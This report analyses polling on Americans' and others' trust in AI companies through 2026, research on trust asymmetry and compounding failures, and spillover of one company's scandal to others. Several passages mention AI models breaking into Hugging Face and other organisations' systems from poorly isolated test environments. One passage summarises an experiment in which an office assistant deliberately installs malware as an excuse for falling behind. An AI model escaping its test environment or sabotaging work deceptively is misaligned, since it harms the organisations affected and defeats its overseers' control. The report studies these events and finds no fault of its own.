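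The surveys differ on which party's supporters lost trust. In Morning Consult's data, Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Gallup found the largest fall among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, though they remained the most trusting group. Both results could be right, because Gallup compared one May with the next. If Democrats' trust rose during 2025 and then fell, the two changes would partly cancel out in its figures.

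Distrust differs more consistently by party. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society, against 47% of Republicans. Worry about AI is still common in both parties.

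Income divides Americans at least as sharply. Adults in households earning over $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those in households earning under $50,000 gave them −22. Quinnipiac had found a similar split a year earlier, when 60% of people with household incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do them more good than harm. People with less money may expect more of the losses and fewer of the gains from AI. If so, their distrust is more about whom the companies serve than about whether the companies can secure a model.

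Outside the United States, trust was mostly rising. Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. In April 2026, net trust ranged from 80.4 in Nigeria to 3.0 in Canada, and the United States ranked 21st with 18.0. Over the previous year, ChatGPT's score rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 9.9 in India and 8.2 in Brazil. It fell in the United States, Canada and Australia.

Laughlin concludes that distrust is almost entirely a problem of the English-speaking developed world. That is roughly right about where trust was falling, but less so about where it was low, since the Netherlands, Sweden and Russia all scored below the United States. Britain was an exception to the decline, with ChatGPT's score there rising by 4.6 points. But *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons said in the autumn that they were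 not fans of the AI giants.

People abroad have become more nervous about AI even as trust has risen. Stanford HAI reports that across 30 countries, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who felt nervous about them rose to 52%. India had the sharpest increase in nervousness, at 14 points, yet Indians' trust in ChatGPT was among the highest in the world and rose again over the following year.

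### More use, less trust

Americans used AI more as their opinion of it worsened. Morning Consult found that chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May that 65% of adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11% in two years. The levels differ because the pollsters defined use differently.

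The contrast between use and trust is sharpest in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 51% of Americans used AI for research, up from 37%, but only 21% trusted the results. Most of the others had some trust. According to Texas Scorecard (2026), 76% thought they could trust AI "hardly ever" or "only some of the time". These findings need not conflict, because occasional trust may be enough for a first search.

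People also tend to think AI is better for them than for society. In the ABC poll, 50% of Americans thought AI was good for them personally and 42% thought it was good for society. Morning Consult's respondents expected it to improve their daily lives and healthcare but to damage privacy and democracy. They gave themselves a net score of plus 16 for using AI responsibly, 30 points higher than AI companies, which may be why distrust of the companies does not stop them from using AI.

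People who cannot afford a doctor may use AI for medical advice even if they are uncomfortable with it. Several people in Navigator's focus groups used AI to save money on healthcare, and one uninsured woman from North Carolina had sent ChatGPT pictures of her freckles. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable.

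The summer's failures do not seem to have driven most users away. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), a survey from October 1–5, found that 46% of people had a favourable opinion of AI and that a larger share used it every week. Navigator had put weekly use at 49% the previous December.

### What the dates rule out

A failure can't explain distrust measured before it happened, but news reports can make it hard to tell which came first. Semafor reported Gallup's May results on July 29, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, so readers could easily have mistaken them for a reaction to the breach. The table sorts the main surveys by interview date.

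| Survey | Interviews | Result | Change from an earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before July 21, 2026** | | | |
| Morning Consult tracking, in Laughlin | Daily, to April 30 | Average net trust of 8.5 in ten AI brands | Down 3.6 points since October 2025 |
| Bentley University survey, in Gallup | May 4–11 | 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Down 4 points in a year |
| Pew, in Park | June 22–28 | 52% more concerned than excited | Up 2 points in a year |
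| Navigator Research, contested districts | Published July 1 | 23% favourable to AI companies | None given |
| **After July 21, 2026** | | | |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28 | 64% think AI is developing too quickly | None given |
| Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | Published September 30 | 53% expect more harm than good | Down 2 points since March |
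| Navigator Research, national | October 1–5 | 46% favourable to AI | Up 4 points in a month |
| ABC News | Published October 21 | 57% think AI is bad for society | None given |

The two series that come closest to measuring trust in companies, Morning Consult's and Gallup's, end before the breach. The break-ins, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the dismissals at OpenAI therefore did not cause the decline in those series. If these events lowered trust, they did so after it had already dropped.

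Older failures could still have played a part. Laughlin observes that trust began to fall during a run of bad headlines in late 2025 about layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings). Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, but Morning Consult's average kept rising for two more months. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, just after the peak. This timing is consistent with the lawsuits having hurt trust, but equally consistent with the layoffs having done so.

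Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in Gemini rose by 6 points while net trust in xAI fell by 5.5. A general fear of AI should have lowered both, so something specific to each brand must also have mattered, though not necessarily a failure. OpenAI, the target of those lawsuits, lost 2.2 points, less than half as much as the AI search company Perplexity, which lost 5.4. Familiarity, advertising or a better product might explain as much as any scandal.

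Quinnipiac provides the best comparison for the period after July because it asked the same question in March and September. The share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year before March. By late September, after the Hugging Face breach, Coxon's posts and Google's admission, it was two points lower than in March. In Navigator's polls, favourable views of AI rose from 42% in September to 46% a month later, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. The news from early September may have caused a brief dip, but two polls are too few to show whether September was unusually bad or October unusually good.

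These results are evidence against a large and lasting effect on opinion of AI, but they don't show that trust in the companies held up. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Without an earlier answer to the same question, that figure doesn't show what effect, if any, the summer's events had. The same limitation applies to YouGov's September question about control of models and its *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), from November.

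The failures may also have had an effect that stable figures don't show. Navigator found that Americans were hearing both good and bad news about AI, and the good news may have offset some of the damage. Trust also had less room to fall, because people who already believe that companies hide their products' dangers learn little from another example. In Morning Consult's May survey, only 12% thought AI leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% thought the companies were upfront about risks.

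The failures may have changed what people fear without changing how many disapprove. From a list of possible AI risks in the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. Misinformation and jobs had topped Morning Consult's list of complaints in May, which did not mention hacking. The two lists are too different to prove a shift. Still, a majority of every age group and party in the ABC poll saw a high risk of hacking by AI, the kind of event that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had just disclosed.

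### Jobs, data centres and politics

Fear for jobs fits the pattern of the decline better than the failures do. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 62% to 75%, the largest increase of any age group, while the share who expected AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Trust also fell the most among young adults. Marco Marabelli, who teaches computer information systems at Bentley, thinks students and young professionals are afraid their future depends on how far companies use AI instead of people.

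The timing also fits, since the share of Americans who expected job losses dipped slightly in 2025, when trust was rising, and jumped in 2026, when trust fell. But this pattern rests on three surveys, and the influence could run the other way, because people who distrust businesses will expect them to replace staff. Pessimism about jobs also predates the decline in trust. CBS News (2026) found in May that a majority of Americans expected AI to take away jobs, as they had throughout the previous year. If job fears caused the fall in trust, they must have become more intense or more personal, for instance among graduates looking for their first job.

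AI data centres are a weaker explanation for the fall in trust, though they matter a good deal in local politics. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% of Americans opposed one in their community, with many citing electricity costs (72%) or water use (64%). In September, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) also found 65% opposed. Opposition was therefore strong before the breach and apparently no higher two months after it, though this comparison relies on two different pollsters.

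Some of this opposition comes from distrust, which UMass Poll's respondents cited as a reason for opposing a data centre, along with the environment, land use and utility bills. Their distrust was of AI and the industry in general. A data centre can also give people their first direct dealings with the industry. Someone who hardly noticed the Hugging Face breach may well notice a higher electricity bill, and they can resent paying for a company's computers without thinking the company incompetent or dishonest.

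Part of the decline may reflect general bad feeling towards business rather than views of AI. In the survey where trust in businesses' use of AI fell by four points, the share of Americans who thought businesses had a positive effect on people's lives also fell by four points, from 65% to 61%. Distrust of the federal government rose from 69% to 74%. Eight in ten thought businesses had raised prices more than they needed to, and respondents who were angry about prices might well give lower answers to any question about trusting businesses. But general bad feeling probably does not explain everything, because the share who believed AI does more harm than good rose by eight points, twice the drop in positive views of business.

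Distrust of technology firms and their owners also predates the failures. In 2025, Navigator found that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos all had net favourability of minus 20 or worse, and people in its focus groups complained about the taxes that billionaires pay. In its polling of contested districts, 65% agreed that AI chief executives belonged to "a corrupt elite" that profits from harmful products and manipulates politics. The statement was loaded, so fewer people would probably say this unprompted. In Morning Consult's May survey, large technology companies scored minus 18, slightly worse than AI companies at minus 14. AI companies may have inherited the technology industry's bad reputation, particularly as Google and Meta belong to both groups.

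Party politics can move trust quickly even when the thing people are judging changes little. Between 2024 and 2026, a period in which the presidency changed hands, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%, according to AP-NORC. AI executives have appeared alongside President Trump, and some participants in Navigator's focus groups mentioned technology executives' influence on him. If Democrats now associate AI companies with Trump, this could explain the fall Morning Consult found among them. It could not explain the fall among Republicans in Gallup's survey or the large gap between young and old.

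The rise in trust in some countries is some evidence for these domestic explanations. OpenAI offers much the same ChatGPT in Brazil as in the United States, and Brazilians could also read about the lawsuits, yet their trust in it grew. If the product's faults had been the main cause, trust should have fallen in more countries. But American news organisations may have covered the lawsuits far more heavily than Brazilian ones, and many Brazilians were still forming a first impression of a useful new tool.

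Job fears and general ill will towards business are the best-supported explanations for the decline up to May. The chatbot scandals of 2025 may also have contributed. For the months since July, no survey in the table measures trust in the same companies before and after the breach.

### How researchers could measure the effect

Researchers could isolate the effect of a failure by comparing the change in trust in the company responsible with the change in similar companies that had no failure, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose OpenAI's net trust had dropped from 9 to 2 after the breach, while a comparable company's dropped from 9 to 7. The second company's two-point drop estimates how far trust in OpenAI would have fallen anyway because of job fears, politics and other news. The estimated effect of the breach would be the remaining five points of OpenAI's seven-point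 drop.

The method works only if trust in the companies would have moved in parallel without the failure. Gemini would be a poor comparison on its own, because trust in it had been rising for a year while trust in OpenAI fell. A better comparison would be a weighted average of several companies whose trust levels had closely tracked OpenAI's before July 21.

They would also need comparison companies that the breach did not affect. Anthropic and Meta soon announced their own break-ins, but Google's did not become public until September 18, which leaves nearly two months for comparison. If the breach made people distrust every AI developer, however, Google's score would have fallen too, and the method would understate the damage to OpenAI. Adding software companies that do not develop large models, and some brands outside technology, would help show how far the damage had spread.

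Because the disclosures came on different dates, researchers could repeat the test for each one. If OpenAI lost trust relative to Google in late July, and Google lost trust relative to OpenAI in late September, a general change of mood would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers should also report trust and distrust separately, since 44% of Americans were undecided about OpenAI in the spring.

Such a study needs many interviews. If it surveyed a separate sample of 1,000 people for each company in each period, and opinions were as divided as they were about OpenAI in the spring, the margin of error on the estimated effect would be about nine points, so the study could easily miss a real five-point loss. With samples of 5,000, the margin would be about four points. Morning Consult surveys people every day and reaches between 700 and 5,000 a month for each brand in each country, so its data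 could be enough to detect a large effect for the best-covered brands, but perhaps not a small one.

Researchers could run a cheaper test using surveys that were already under way when a story broke. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, and the report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents appeared on September 26. Researchers could compare people who answered before that date with those who answered after it, adjusting for the ways early and late respondents tend to differ. AP-NORC's main question was about the pace of AI development, so the comparison would test whether the news made people want AI to slow down. People might want that without losing trust in any particular company.

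## Why does each new failure weigh more than the last?

A failure often lowers trust in a company by more than an equally notable success raises it. Psychologists call this trust asymmetry, and it is one reason companies struggle to recover from a bad year. The asymmetry does not imply that a third failure does more damage than the first. Researchers have tested the asymmetry in several industries since the early 1990s but have seldom shown people one failure after another, so there is far less evidence on whether the damage grows each time.

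### A nuclear plant and 45 news events

The best-known evidence comes from psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), which described a survey about an imaginary nuclear power plant in the respondents' community. Respondents read 45 hypothetical news events, 26 favourable and 19 unfavourable, and reported how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Some events were paired opposites, such as good and poor record keeping.

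Slovic's article reported only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White describe a reanalysis that used all 103 respondents' answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, an unfavourable event lowered trust by 4.73 points and a favourable one raised it by 3.07.

Individual events varied widely around these averages. Falsified records did the most damage, and a cover-up and an official's lie to the government were also among the five worst. A serious accident that the managers brought under control did less damage than almost any other unfavourable event. Among the favourable events, respondents gave the most credit for a local board with the authority to close the plant. Five years without problems ranked about halfway down that list, and one year ranked near the bottom.

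Slovic thought bad events affect trust more than good ones partly because they are easier to notice. An accident or a lie is a definite incident, whereas good management mostly means that nothing goes wrong. He asked how many positive events a day of safe operation represents. People also need many honest acts to conclude that someone is honest, but only a few lies to conclude the opposite. Bad news is also more believable to them. In an experiment that Eiser and White cite, people were more likely to trust a message that a food colouring was harmful than one that it was safe.

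Slovic also recognised that distrust colours how people interpret later events. If so, one failure could make the next more damaging, but his survey could not test this because respondents rated each event separately, "as though it were the only event", as he explained when archiving the data (Slovic, 1998, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*).

### People who were already suspicious

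Many of the people Slovic surveyed already disliked nuclear power. They may have reacted more strongly to bad news because it matched their beliefs, a tendency called confirmation bias.

*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) used two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, to test how existing trust affects people's reactions to news. People who distrusted the industry reported less trust than other respondents after both bad and good news. In the nuclear survey, they also considered bad news more informative than good news, and rated it as more informative than people who trusted the industry did. A company with a bad reputation therefore benefits less from good news and may suffer more from bad news.

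Confirmatory bias explains only part of the asymmetry. *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most of the public opposed. Respondents with clear views mostly interpreted events to fit those views. But bad news had more effect than good news on people with intermediate attitudes, who had no strong view to confirm.

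This matters for AI companies because so many people are undecided about them. Poortinga and Pidgeon's result suggests that a publicised failure would affect these people more than a comparable success would. But someone who has never thought about OpenAI may not react like someone with mixed feelings about genetically modified food, and may not read the story at all.

When people start with a good opinion of an industry, good events can affect their trust more than bad ones. Eiser and White presented six good and six bad events as happening in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad events affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good events did, but the opposite was true for the pharmaceutical industry.

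People's existing opinions also limit how much a disaster turns them against a technology. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident, and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

### Incidents, policies and cover-ups

The size of the asymmetry also depends on the kind of news researchers compare. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, reexamined Slovic's data and separated single incidents from general policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. Bad incidents lowered trust by 5.10 points, while good ones raised it by 2.50. For policies, the figures were much closer, at 4.35 and 3.64.

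A follow-up study used clearer examples and a scale from −3 to +3. Good and bad policies at a nuclear plant had effects of almost the same size (1.69 and 1.68 points), while bad incidents still had nearly twice the effect of good ones. Only 36 people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern matches the larger dataset.

Most of the damaging news about AI companies in 2026 concerned incidents, and the companies often responded with policies, such as OpenAI's tighter controls on research. White and Eiser's findings suggest that announcing a policy is more promising than publicising a single good deed. But White and Eiser told their participants to assume that the policy existed. A company must also persuade people that it follows the policies it announces.

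People also judge managers by how they handled uncertainty, not only by how things turned out. In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) asked participants about managers who either acted on signs of danger or dismissed them, turned out to be right or wrong, and either told the public or kept quiet. Participants preferred caution and openness, and cared little about whether the managers had been right. An openly reported false alarm raised trust. In Eiser and White's fuller account of one of these experiments, trust fell heavily only when managers missed a real danger and hid it.

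Later work gave more weight to accuracy. White and Johnson (2010) combined seven studies in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* and found that managers' skill at telling danger from safety affected trust in them, as did their caution and openness.

By these standards, OpenAI missed a danger when it handled the June 27 alert, and later admitted it. Google contacted the victims of Gemini's break-ins but said nothing publicly for seven weeks, which was closer to concealment. If people react to AI companies as they did to the imaginary plant, Google's silence could have damaged trust in the company more than the break-ins did.

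Some evidence also suggests that the asymmetry is stronger when people are let down personally. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had Chinese students play a game for money. Each could take a safe 10 yuan or let a partner, actually simulated by a computer, divide 30 yuan equally or selfishly. Students' willingness to rely on a partner fell by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale after they learned that the partner had been selfish, but rose by only 0.40 after they learned that the partner had been fair.

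That difference was only just statistically significant, and Zhu and colleagues found no asymmetry among other students who received a description instead of an experience. However, Slovic's respondents had only read about the plant, and their answers were clearly asymmetric. Bad news about AI companies may therefore still affect people more than good news, even though most people only read about the failures.

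### Asymmetry without bias

Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly could still lose trust faster than they regained it, so Slovic's asymmetry need not be a flaw in human judgement. Suppose a company is either careless or careful, and an observer initially puts the chance that it is careless at 20%. A careless company has a 60% chance of a publicised failure in any year, and a careful one has a 20% chance. These numbers are invented for illustration.

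Suppose a failure is three times as likely at a careless company as at a careful one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says an observer who sees a failure should triple the odds that the company is careless. If the observer first put the chance of carelessness at 20%, the odds were 1 to 4, or 0.25. One failure raises them to 0.75, which is a 43% chance.

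A year without a failure is weaker evidence about how careful a company is than a year with one. If a careless company has a 40% chance of a clean year and a careful one has an 80% chance, a clean year halves the odds that the company is careless, while a year with a failure triples them.

| Year | Odds that the company is careless | Chance that it is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 20% |
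| First failure | 0.75 | 43% |
| Second failure | 2.25 | 69% |
| Third failure | 6.75 | 87% |
| First clean year | 3.38 | 77% |
| Second clean year | 1.69 | 63% |
| Third clean year | 0.84 | 46% |
| Fourth clean year | 0.42 | 30% |
| Fifth clean year | 0.21 | 17% |

After three bad years, the observer needs five clean ones to return to their original view of the company. After only three clean years, they still think the company is more than twice as likely to be careless as they did at the start. Trust recovers this slowly even though the observer is not biased or resentful, because careless companies often get through a year without a publicised failure. A clean year is therefore only weak evidence that a company is careful.

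A failure moves the odds that a company is careless more than a clean year does only when failures are fairly rare. In this kind of example, the two failure rates must add up to less than 100%, and here they add up to 80%. If a careless company failed in 80% of years and a careful one in 40%, a failure would only double the odds, while a clean year would cut them to a third of what they were.

After the break-ins of 2026, an observer might conclude that even careful AI developers have such failures, and then give more credit to a developer with a clean record.

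The asymmetry also doesn't mean that trust must decline over time. At the start of the example, a failure has a 28% chance of occurring and would raise the observer's suspicion to 43%, while a clean year has a 72% chance and would lower it to 11%. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 20%, the observer's starting level of suspicion, because frequent small gains in trust balance the occasional large loss.

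*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) illustrates the same point with a computer simulation that assumes each failure affects trust 1.5 times as much as each success. When the robots were 90% reliable, the total trust lost was 13% of the total gained. Even when they were 30% reliable, it was only 53%, which suggests that other assumptions in the simulation favoured trust. Like the worked example, the simulation shows what follows from certain assumptions, so it is not evidence of how people behave.

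### What the example leaves out

The observer in the example treats each failure as independent evidence, but several reports can come from a single failure. On July 28, a week after announcing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI updated its statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), to explain that the models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool for managing software packages. The update gave new information about the same breach.

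In August, OpenAI disclosed incidents during tests by outside evaluators and wrote that they "point to the same broader challenge" as the breach. If weak isolation of test environments caused both the breach and these incidents, anyone who knew about the breach should have been less surprised by the rest. Suppose a second report is 60% likely if the company is careless and 50% likely if it is careful. That report should raise the observer's suspicion from 43% to 47%, not to 69%. A reader who mistook three reports of one failure for three separate failures would reach 87% when the evidence justified only 43%.

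Mills reported tens of thousands of incidents, which is an extreme case. Many of them may share a few causes, so tripling the odds for each one would be a mistake.

A later report about the same incident can still add independent evidence. OpenAI's August report on the breach, for example, revealed that staff had let the test continue despite an alert. That is stronger evidence of carelessness than another break-in through the same flaw would be. Observers need to consider what each report adds, which they can't reliably judge from the number of headlines.

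Failures that never become public cause the opposite problem. In the example, a clean year means a year without a publicised failure. If a careless company hid half of its failures, its yearly chance of a publicised failure would drop from 60% to 30%, close to the careful company's 20%. A clean year would then be very weak evidence that a company was careful, and an observer 87% sure that it was careless would need 25 clean years, instead of five, to drop back below 20%. Companies that want credit for a clean record therefore need a way to show that they are not hiding failures.

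Old failures become less relevant when a company replaces its managers or fixes its procedures, but the example also assumes that a company never changes. British opinion on biotechnology recovered faster than trust asymmetry would predict. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) examined surveys from before, during and after a series of food scares. In 1996, the government announced that people might get a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef. In 1998, a scientist claimed that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats, and a 1999 study suggested that pollen from genetically modified maize could harm monarch butterflies.

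The share of Britons with confidence in the industry, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology fell from 40.2% in 1996 to 34.4% in 1999. By 2002 it had risen to 50.3%, even though farmers had discovered in 2000 that they had unknowingly planted unapproved genetically modified seed.

James and Marks suggest that knowledge of science moderated the asymmetry. Press coverage had also become more positive after 1999, and the feared harm from modified crops had not appeared. AI companies may not recover as easily, because their models did break into other organisations' systems.

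Laboratory evidence on whether trust recovers is mixed. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) found in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* that people were less certain of their beliefs about those who behaved badly than about those who behaved well, and revised them more readily. This could make it easier to forgive someone after a mistaken first impression. But in *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants who worked with an AI system through a phase of errors reported no recovery in trust afterwards, even though their joint performance with the system returned to its earlier level. Neither experiment was about a company, and an AI company's reputation probably depends on how people judge both its staff and its product.

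### Adding up or compounding?

Distrust can also change how people interpret the next report. As a result, failures might compound rather than just add up, with earlier failures giving a later one more weight than it would have had alone.

Each failure in the worked example multiplies the odds by the same number, so the failures add up without compounding. Their effects seem to differ, however, when measured in percentage points. The first raises the observer's suspicion by 23 points, the second by 26 and the third by 18. A researcher who looked only at the first two might wrongly conclude that failures compound, while one who looked only at the last two might conclude that people were getting used to them. Survey scales cause a similar difficulty, since someone who has already chosen "no trust at all" cannot choose anything lower.

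With true compounding, the weight given to each failure changes. Suppose the observer came to dislike the company after two failures and therefore treated the third as multiplying the odds by five instead of three. Suspicion would then rise from 69% to 92%, rather than to 87%.

Crisis communication researchers call an organisation's earlier crises its crisis history. Jong and Broekman (2021), in *Crisis history and hindsight*, report that a 2004 experiment by Timothy Coombs found that a history of similar crises made a new one more threatening to an organisation's reputation. This was true even when the organisation was a victim or the new crisis was an accident.

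Coombs's result could reflect the damage from separate crises adding up rather than compounding. An organisation with two crises should have a worse reputation than one with a single crisis, even if both crises had equal weight. Adding up also fits his experiment better, because crisis history lowered people's view of the organisation mostly directly, rather than by making them hold it more responsible for the new crisis.

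To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people who read about an earlier failure, a new failure, both or neither. Suppose trust was 60 among people who read about neither and 50 among those who read about only one. The failures would only add up if trust was 40 among people who read about both, but would compound if it was 30. Researchers would also need to consider what the earlier failure was like, since *Unearthing the facets of crisis history in crisis communication* (2023) criticised previous work for treating crisis history as one-dimensional.

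A good reputation could protect a company in two ways. It could work like a bank balance, so that each crisis does the same damage but a respected company starts with more goodwill to lose. Or it could work as a halo, so that the crisis itself does less damage. In UConn Today's *When Navigating a Timeline Full of Crises*, a researcher named Page describes the halo as a case where "the reputational cost of a crisis goes down" because of people's existing attitude. Coombs and a colleague called the opposite the velcro effect, a form of compounding in which a bad reputation attracts extra damage.

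The two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max show how a second failure can change how people judge the first. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157. Jong and Broekman studied *New York Times* coverage of the month after each crash. After the first, airlines, investigators and victims' relatives reacted fairly neutrally to Boeing, though pilots complained that the company's manual was incomplete. After the second, reactions were largely negative even though the cause was still unclear, and people began to blame Boeing for the first crash as well.

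This reaction was not necessarily biased. A single crash could have had many causes, but two similar crashes of a new aircraft made a common fault more likely. The second crash was also evidence about Boeing's conduct, because it suggested that the company had not fixed the problem after the first.

Failures can therefore compound even for a rational observer. Suppose a careful company learns from its first failure and has a 10% chance of repeating it, while a careless one changes nothing and has an 80% chance. A repeat would be eight times as likely at the careless company, so seeing one would raise the observer's suspicion that the company is careless from 43% to 86%, compared with 69% in the original example.

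This reasoning applies only if the company had time to correct the fault. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, before the Hugging Face breach became public, but Google confirmed them two months after OpenAI announced that breach. A reader who went by the date of the news could have mistaken them for a failure to learn from the breach and judged Google too harshly. It is fairer to accuse OpenAI of not acting on a warning, because its staff had seen warning signs weeks before the breach.

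The closest thing to a direct test of whether failures compound is an experimental survey of 393 student nurses about how managers handled risks at work (Conchie and Burns, 2008, *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*). A lack of communication about those risks lowered the nurses' trust by more than open communication raised it. When the nurses then received further information, bad news reduced trust among those whose trust was already low, and good news raised it only among those whose trust was already high.

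So the same bad news did more harm after a bad start, as compounding predicts. The effect was weaker on what the nurses intended to do than on what they believed. The study had only two steps, and the first was poor communication, not an accident or a broken promise. Nurses also depend on their managers every day, while most people don't depend on OpenAI in that way.

Other findings suggest that later failures might matter less. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* notes that judgements of trust become more resistant to new information as a relationship develops. If the same is true of distrust, a company's tenth failure might hardly affect its firmest critics. Compounding would then be strongest among people who are suspicious but undecided.

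On present evidence, failures clearly add up, and they probably compound when a company repeats a mistake it had time to fix or when its audience already distrusts it. The evidence does not show that every new failure weighs more than the last. Eiser and White pointed out in 2006 that their experiments had tested only single pieces of news, and asked what would happen after two, three or four. Nobody appears to have run that experiment for AI companies. The polls taken since July show no sign of strong compounding, but they mostly covered the technology rather than the companies that had failed.

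## Why does one company's failure hurt the others?

Researchers call it spillover when one company's conduct changes people's trust in another. Someone who heard that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, might also have become more suspicious of Google or Anthropic. Experiments have found fairly consistently that people who learn of one AI system's failure think worse of other AI systems, but it is less certain that they think worse of other companies. Studies of carmakers, restaurants and food brands show that a scandal can hurt competitors, leave them unaffected or help them.

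### From one algorithm to the next

The largest set of experiments is about government agencies. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with a total of 3,724 participants. In the first, participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the original news report, and half read that a person had. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes in the same job in Kentucky.

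The other studies followed much the same pattern with different benefits and states. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (unlikely to make mistakes) to 7 (likely).

| Study | Another algorithm | Another person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, 205 people | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.48 |
| Social security, representative US sample of 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.51 |
| Fraud checks, 202 technology specialists | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.52 |
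| Unemployment benefits, 502 people | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.67 |
| Unemployment benefits, 403 people: no mention of differences | 5.28 | 4.39 | 0.89 |
| Same study: told that the algorithms differ | 4.64 | 4.45 | 0.19 |

In the first four studies, the gap was 0.34 to 0.55 standard deviations, which is small to medium by the usual conventions. Technology specialists generalised about as much as everyone else.

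The failures also affected what people said they would do. Some participants read about a faulty algorithm, then said how inclined they would be to apply for disability benefits from their own state if it used an algorithm. Others read about a faulty official and answered the same question for a state that used a person. The first group was less inclined to apply. In another study, 200 people read about a failure in one police department's efforts to prevent child abuse, then rated their trust in a police department elsewhere. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 if both departments used an algorithm and 4.02 if both used a person. Some of that gap may come from a dislike of algorithms in police work, even when none has failed.

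The same doubt applies to the other results, because every participant read about a failure. Longoni and colleagues showed that people expect worse of a second algorithm than of a second person, but not how much the first failure changed those expectations. In several studies, they told all participants that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong in general. This reduces the doubt, but participants could still have assumed that algorithms made more of those errors than people did.

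### One badly behaved assistant

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) did include a comparison without wrongdoing. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and the download also disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally.

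People held one assistant's misconduct against the others, whether the assistants were chatbots or humans. The misconduct raised the rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, and of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the increases was not statistically significant.

The second experiment had 684 participants. The assistant was now named Ezal, and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, about two-fifths of the increase for Ezal itself. When Ezal was human, the rating of humans in general rose only from 4.05 to 4.15.

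Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but participants' initial views suggest a milder reading. Participants already thought humans fairly likely to behave badly, so one more dishonest office worker gave them little reason to change their view of people in general. They had much less experience of AI, so they could reasonably learn more from a single case. The first experiment is the closer parallel to AI companies, since OpenAI and Google are in the same trade, as two personal assistants are. Its result suggests that AI companies could suffer from each other's misconduct even if people judged them by the same standard as humans.

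### Why AI systems seem alike

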